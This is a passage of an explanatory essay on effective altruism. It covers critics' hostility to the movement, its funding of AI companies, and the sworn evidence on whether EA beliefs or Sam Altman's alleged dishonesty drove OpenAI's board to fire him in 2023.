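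Most of the replies opposed ostracism. Some commenters argued that people could learn skills at such a company and later use them on safety, or that if effective altruists stayed away, less careful people would take their places. One called shunning safety-conscious staff "a huge error". Another doubted that it could work, because researchers who build AI far outnumber those who try to make it safe. A third promised to tell such people that their work was very harmful but stay cordial with them, applying the distinction between a harmful act and a bad person. At least one reader refused to associate with anyone doing serious capabilities research. About four years later, a participant who had argued against the original writer conceded that the writer had been closer to the truth, but added that both had missed the better question of whether anyone could clearly separate safety research from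 capabilities research.

The movement has also helped build the industry. According to an index of Scott Alexander's blog, he wrote that most of a $580 million funding round for Anthropic, a rival of OpenAI, came from effective altruists and rationalists who believed its promises about safety. Bankman-Fried's FTX supplied $500 million of it. Some effective altruists think their movement is far too friendly to AI builders. More recently, another EA Forum commenter complained that 80,000 Hours still advertised dozens of "AI safety" jobs at Anthropic and OpenAI, which he considered among the most reckless corporations on Earth. He thought the companies used such staff to look responsible.

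Younger effective altruists still worry about AI. 34th Street Magazine's *Saving Everyone, Everywhere, Across Space and Time* (2026) described college-aged members of the movement as determined to save humanity from it.

### Do people hate the movement because they feel judged?

Hanania's explanation for the hostility resembles an idea that the psychologists Julia Minson and Benoît Monin tested in *Do-Gooder Derogation* (2012), a pair of studies of how meat-eaters see vegetarians. In the first study, participants listed words they associated with vegetarians, and 47% gave negative ones. The more a participant expected vegetarians to feel morally superior, the more negative the words were. In the second, participants rated vegetarians either before or after reporting how they thought vegetarians would judge meat-eaters' morals. Those who imagined the judgement first gave vegetarians lower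 ratings.

The second result is more useful because the researchers controlled the order, so it suggests that expecting to be judged causes some of the dislike. This supports part of Hanania's explanation. But he also claims that people secretly suspect the criticism is correct, and the experiments don't show that. People may resent being looked down on whether or not they feel guilty. One of Hanania's commenters made this point about PETA, the animal rights group. He thought people hated its members for being obnoxious busybodies about something most people don't consider a problem. Another limitation is that the experiments were about vegetarians, who are far more familiar to most people than effective altruists are.

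There is some evidence that outsiders hear a judgement in how the movement describes itself. Current Affairs' *Defective Altruism* (2022), an attack from the left, complained that the movement's name implies that everyone else is ineffective and unaltruistic. A user of The Motte, a discussion forum, agreed in *Culture War Roundup for the week of December 4, 2023* that the name was "an implicit insult", but thought the insult "kinda deserved". Later that month, the pseudonymous blogger Bentham's Bulldog (2023), in *Freddie DeBoer Is Wrong About Effective Altruism*, likened the movement's critics to a very intelligent man who talked nonsense as soon as the subject was veganism. Like Hanania, the blogger took bad arguments as a sign that something other than reasoning was behind them.

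But many critics have reasons that don't depend on guilt. Current Affairs argued that utilitarianism leads to horrifying conclusions, such as feeding a baby to sharks if that would protect enough other people from disease. An EA Forum post, *What Makes Outreach to Progressives Hard*, noted that progressives often object to the relationship between donors and recipients, even when the aid works. After a judge sentenced Bankman-Fried in March 2024, the philosopher Leif Wenar called in Wired for putting his "ruinous philosophy" on trial too. Guilt about not giving to malaria charities is an unlikely explanation for anger at a man who stole billions of dollars. Schliesser (2024), in *On Shallow Ponds and Effective Altruism*, counted Wenar's article as one of two "mighty takedowns" of the movement at the time.

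Few people outside Hanania's own comment section seem to have responded to his essay. The most common objection there was that he could explain disagreement only as a defect in the people who disagreed. One reader wrote that critics dislike effective altruism because it strikes them as "profoundly immoral", and that utilitarians can't see this because they translate every other morality into their own. Another doubted that the typical person knew enough about the movement to feel insulted by it, and blamed negative press coverage. A third, who liked the movement, thought Hanania had missed the politics: the right dislikes spending money on Africans, and the left dislikes what it sees as a club of libertarian technologists. This reader added that left-wing critics might warm to effective altruists if they called people Hitler more often, since the left's own campaigners rely on guilt and the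 movement mostly avoids it.

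## Did effective altruist beliefs drive the board's decision?

Effective altruist beliefs mostly did not drive the decision, judging by what the people involved have since said under oath. The four directors fired Altman because they no longer believed what he told them. Much of the case against him came from two of his executives, Sutskever and Murati, neither of whom was known as an effective altruist. But fear of AI played a part. Several of the directors' complaints were about safety checks, and a dishonest chief executive is more alarming if you think his products could one day be catastrophic.

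### What each explanation predicts

In November 2023 many people assumed that OpenAI's directors had fired Sam Altman because they were afraid of AI and wanted to slow it down. If so, Toner and McCauley, the two directors with ties to effective altruism, probably proposed firing him and persuaded the others. They would have complained that OpenAI was moving too fast or that its models were too dangerous.

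The board said it fired Altman because he had not been candid. If that was the real reason, we would expect to find specific false statements, including some unrelated to safety, and complaints from people who worked closely with him, regardless of their views on AI.

A lie about a safety review fits both explanations, since it would bother a director who fears AI and one who simply dislikes being lied to. It is more useful to know who began the effort to remove Altman and whether the complaints about his honesty went beyond safety.

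### The quarrel over Toner's paper

The early evidence came mostly from anonymous sources. In October 2023 Toner co-wrote *Decoding Intentions*, a paper on how governments and companies can show that they mean what they say about AI. The paper praised Anthropic for holding back its chatbot until ChatGPT was out, and seemed to accuse OpenAI of "stoking the flames of AI hype". When Altman confronted her about it, Toner defended the paper, but she later apologised to the board for not foreseeing how people might read it.

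According to The New Yorker, Altman then approached other directors one at a time about replacing her. When they compared their conversations with him, some felt that he had misrepresented them as supporting the idea. A person familiar with Altman's view told the magazine that he had been "ham-fisted" but had not tried to manipulate the board.

The paper shows that Toner admired Anthropic's caution, which fits the first explanation. Altman's reported conduct afterward fits the second, because a director who learns that a colleague has made up an opinion and attributed it to her has a grievance, whatever she thinks about AI.

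The Wall Street Journal added that executives had discussed Toner on Slack about two days before the firing. They reportedly wrote that the real problem was effective altruism and that OpenAI needed to shed its ties to the movement. Sutskever was in the channel, but his later testimony makes it unlikely that the discussion turned him against Altman, as some people inferred. He had been considering Altman's removal for at least a year. He also thought it "not far from obviously inappropriate" for a director to publish an article like Toner's, and at one point he supported removing her.

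### OpenAI's review and Toner's reply

In March 2024 OpenAI announced the results of an investigation by the law firm WilmerHale, which had reviewed 30,000 documents and conducted dozens of interviews. In its summary, OpenAI attributed the firing to a breakdown of trust between Altman and the board, and ruled out concerns about product safety, the pace of development and the company's finances as causes. It also said the directors had acted within their authority, but that Altman's conduct had not required them to remove him.

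This supports the second explanation, but OpenAI published only the summary, and a company selling AI had an interest in denying that its directors thought the product unsafe. Shivon Zilis, a former director, later testified that the law firm had not told the public what really happened, though she was hardly neutral, since Elon Musk's lawyers represented her. McCauley testified that she had doubted whether Bret Taylor, the new chairman, could be impartial about Altman, who had earlier proposed him for the board. Sutskever said he had no reason to doubt the independence of Taylor or Summers, but was too far removed to judge the investigation.

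Toner gave her side on a podcast in 2024 and told much the same story in sworn testimony, as Robertson, Lopatto and Field noted in *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman’s battle*. She learned that ChatGPT existed from screenshots on Twitter. This did not surprise her, because by then she was used to the board being poorly informed.

### What people said under oath

The fullest evidence comes from Musk's lawsuit accusing OpenAI, which he co-founded, of abandoning its nonprofit mission. Musk's lawyers wanted Altman to look dishonest, while OpenAI's wanted the old board to look amateurish and close to Anthropic, so between them they asked about both explanations.

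OpenAI's lawyer and Musk's both questioned Sutskever on 1 October 2025. According to the *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript*, he had written a 52-page memo that began by accusing Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying" and of setting his executives against one another. He sent it only to D'Angelo, Toner and McCauley, the three directors who did not work at OpenAI, and he thought D'Angelo had probably asked for it. Most or all of the screenshots in it came from Murati. Sutskever had been waiting for a board majority that was "not obviously friendly with Sam", which came about when several directors left for various reasons. So he had wanted Altman gone well before the quarrel over Toner's paper.

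Sutskever repeated his main accusations at the trial in May 2026, according to Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026). Toner also testified that the process began when he came to her with his concerns, which is the opposite of what one would expect if the effective altruists had recruited everyone else. *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’* (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026) quoted her as saying that there was "no one single cause" and reported that she described a pattern involving Altman's honesty and his resistance to oversight. But Fortune (2024) reported that Sutskever had also raised alarms about Altman's inattention to the risks of AI.

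Murati's motives look simpler. She testified that her concerns were "completely management related", as Field reported in *Mira Murati’s deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman’s ouster*. In a document from September 2022, she complained to Altman of "constant panic" and shifting priorities. She also wrote that he wanted $100 million in revenue and didn't mind how OpenAI got it.

McCauley's deposition is the best evidence of what the outside directors were thinking. Heath reports in *‘Sideshow’ concerns and billionaire dreams* that a lawyer asked her about six incidents, and she agreed that each had contributed to the decision. The "safety board" was an internal group that reviewed new models before release.

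| What Altman allegedly did | About AI safety? | About something he misstated or withheld? |
|---|---|---|
| Dragged his feet over adding an AI safety expert to the board of directors | Yes | No |
| Said that the safety board had approved three enhancements to GPT-4, when it had not approved them all | Yes | Yes |
| Did not disclose that a test of GPT-4 in India had skipped the safety board's review | Yes | Yes |
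| Did not tell the directors before OpenAI released ChatGPT | Partly | Yes |
| Misrepresented McCauley as saying that Toner should obviously leave | No | Yes |
| Said, wrongly, that the legal department thought GPT-4 Turbo needed no safety review | Yes | Yes |

Safety comes up often, but five of the six incidents are about what Altman said or failed to say. None is a complaint that OpenAI's models were too powerful or that it was building them too quickly.

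Toner described other incidents that had little to do with AI safety. Altman had not told the directors that he owned OpenAI's startup fund, although he was supposed to have no financial interest in the company. D'Angelo began asking about the fund after other investors and founders questioned him at a dinner. Altman had also tried to remove D'Angelo over a conflict of interest that, in Toner's view, clearly did not meet the board's agreed standard. And he had wanted to give several hundred thousand dollars to the political campaign of Will Hurd, whom he expected to rejoin the board. Toner, McCauley and D'Angelo objected, and he dropped the idea.

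Altman denies that he was dishonest. KEYT reported that he testified there had been "misunderstandings" and said, "I was not trying to deceive the board". The jury rejected Musk's suit (Tabios, 2026, *Jury rejects Elon Musk’s lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*). But the case was about OpenAI's turn from its original mission, so the verdict doesn't settle whether Altman misled his directors.

The evidence for the last incident in the table is fairly good, because Murati testified about it firsthand. *Under Threat of Perjury, OpenAI’s Former CTO Is Admitting Some Very Interesting* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports that Altman had told her OpenAI's lawyers had cleared the model to skip the review. When a lawyer asked her whether Altman was telling the truth, she said no. Sutskever had included the matter in his memo on her word alone, and he admitted in his deposition that he didn't know whether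 the model had gone through the review.

Toner and McCauley have reason to prefer the explanation that the board fired Altman for dishonesty, since the explanation based on effective altruism makes them look like zealots. Sutskever and Murati have less reason to protect the movement, although both have since founded AI companies that compete with OpenAI. Sutskever accused Altman of lying despite having billions of dollars in OpenAI shares at the time of the firing, still holding a stake when he testified, and believing that OpenAI was probably paying his lawyers.

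### Where fear of AI did matter

The dispute over new directors came closest to a fight about effective altruism. Before the firing, the board considered four AI safety researchers for seats. One of them, Paul Christiano, is a self-described effective altruist. Toner testified that Altman generally preferred people with startup experience and did much to cause the resulting deadlock. If he had accepted one of the four, the directors most worried about safety would have gained an ally, which may be why they pushed for these candidates and he resisted.

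McCauley testified that doubts about the board's ability to oversee the business were growing just as the stakes for AI safety "were going to get a lot higher", according to Piedmont Exedra. On this account, her concern about AI made Altman's dishonesty matter more to her. A director of an ordinary software company might have tolerated the same behaviour for longer.

A text message Murati sent Altman during the crisis also suggests that the directors objected to him in particular. She wrote that they "don't care if everyone quits" and just didn't want his "hand on agi". She was paraphrasing them in the middle of a frantic night, but people who merely wanted to slow AI down would have objected to anyone controlling it.

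OpenAI's staff had alleged in their letter that the directors thought destroying the company could be consistent with its mission. Sutskever has since confirmed under oath that Toner said something similar. Executives had told the board that the company would be destroyed unless Altman came back, and that its destruction would be inconsistent with the mission. Toner replied that it would be consistent, and Sutskever remembered her putting it even more bluntly. A committed effective altruist might well say this, but so might anyone who took OpenAI's charter literally. Sutskever could imagine extreme circumstances in which Toner would be right, but he didn't think they existed in November 2023.

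The most suspicious episode is a proposed merger with Anthropic on the weekend after the firing, under which Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, would have taken over OpenAI. The Information's *OpenAI’s Board Approached Anthropic About Merger* reported that the board made the first approach, but Sutskever did not know which side had done so. He was very unhappy about the idea and remembered the other directors as much more supportive, Toner most of all. OpenAI's lawyer pointed out that Toner used to work at Open Philanthropy, and that Holden Karnofsky, who was associated with it, is married to Amodei's sister Daniela, another of Anthropic's leaders.

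If the directors had fired Altman to hand OpenAI to Anthropic, though, they would probably have arranged the merger beforehand. Instead, they put Murati in charge. According to Vocolife's *OpenAI Chaos*, they turned to the merger when she became unwilling to stay on as interim chief executive and the whole executive team was threatening to resign. In testimony quoted in AIChief's *OpenAI Board Eyed Anthropic Merger During "The Blip"*, Toner called it "an option worth considering among our set of difficult options". The talks ended almost at once because Anthropic raised practical obstacles. The episode shows that Toner trusted Anthropic with powerful AI, but it is weak evidence about why she voted to fire Altman.

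### Good reasons, badly handled

Even if the board had good reasons to fire Altman, almost nobody thinks it handled the firing well. An Obsolete article that defended effective altruists against the blame still called the execution "botched". Sutskever said the process was "rushed" because the board was inexperienced in board matters. His memo named several people the directors could question, but he did not speak to them himself. When OpenAI's lawyer asked why not, he answered, "It didn't occur to me." He also remembered no discussion about speaking to them.

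The directors also misjudged the staff. Sutskever had not expected employees "to feel strongly either way", but within three days nearly all of them had threatened to leave. Time reported that the board had counted on support from senior leaders because some had complained to it about Altman.

Murati was the most important of these leaders, and she and Toner still disagree about what went wrong. Toner testified that Murati wanted the board to make its decision look legitimate, but did not see that she could do this herself by telling staff what she had told the directors. Murati "was waiting to see which way the wind would blow", Toner said, and did not realise "that she was the wind". Murati testified that the board's process was neither transparent nor trustworthy, and that OpenAI was at "catastrophic risk of falling apart". They could both be right, but the board should have found out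 whether its main source would speak up before it put the company at risk by relying on her.

The secrecy has a reasonable defence. Sutskever kept the memo from Altman because he thought that Altman, if he knew of the discussions, "would just find a way to make them disappear". Waiting was also risky, since Altman was already trying to remove one of the directors who might vote against him. But this doesn't explain why the board still gave no examples from its 52 pages of accusations after Altman was gone, even though the lack of examples was losing it the argument.

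If the directors wanted to make OpenAI more careful, they failed. Altman returned, and Toner and McCauley, the two directors most concerned about AI risk, lost their seats. Rosie Campbell, who worked on safety at OpenAI, testified that the new directors lacked the safety experience of the old ones. OpenAI later broke up her team and another that worked on controlling very advanced AI. It might have done so even if Toner and McCauley had stayed, but they could have objected.

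Their best answer is that a board must act when it can't believe its chief executive. David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School, testified that a nonprofit's directors should not tolerate false statements about safety reviews, even if the model turns out to be safe. Musk's lawyers paid him $1,500 an hour, and he was assuming their version of the facts was true. The principle is sensible and justifies firing Altman, but it doesn't justify how the board did it.

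It is also unclear whether effective altruism was to blame for the incompetence. Obsolete pointed out that half of the directors who voted for the firing held senior positions at multibillion-dollar companies they had co-founded. It would be odd if Toner and McCauley had led D'Angelo and Sutskever to overlook what they knew about how companies work. The article conceded that the movement would benefit from more respect for experience.

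### Was it a minor mistake?

Alexander was willing to accept some of the blame for the movement. He described the affair as "being part of a board who fired a CEO, then backpedaled", and doubted that it and the Bankman-Fried scandal together cancelled out saving even one life, let alone 200,000. He argued that any movement that does a lot will have some failures.

This is a good answer to anyone who says effective altruists have achieved nothing, but it is a weak reason to have them help run an AI company, because skill at buying bednets is little evidence of skill at serving on a board.

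It is also hard to reconcile with Alexander's own views. He thinks there is "a pretty serious risk of human extinction from AI" in the next few decades. If he's right, control of a leading AI company could matter far more than 200,000 lives. Raising the chance of extinction by one in 40,000 would mean 200,000 expected deaths among the eight billion people alive today. Nobody knows whether the failed firing raised the risk by that much, or at all, but someone with Alexander's beliefs can't dismiss it as minor just by citing work against malaria.

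Hanania's essay mentions the firing only by quoting Alexander's line about people who think the movement does nothing but "cause corporate boardroom drama". It offers no explanation of the firing that this evidence could confirm or refute. Alexander could have disputed the word "cause", since Sutskever wrote the memo, Murati supplied the screenshots and D'Angelo probably asked for them.
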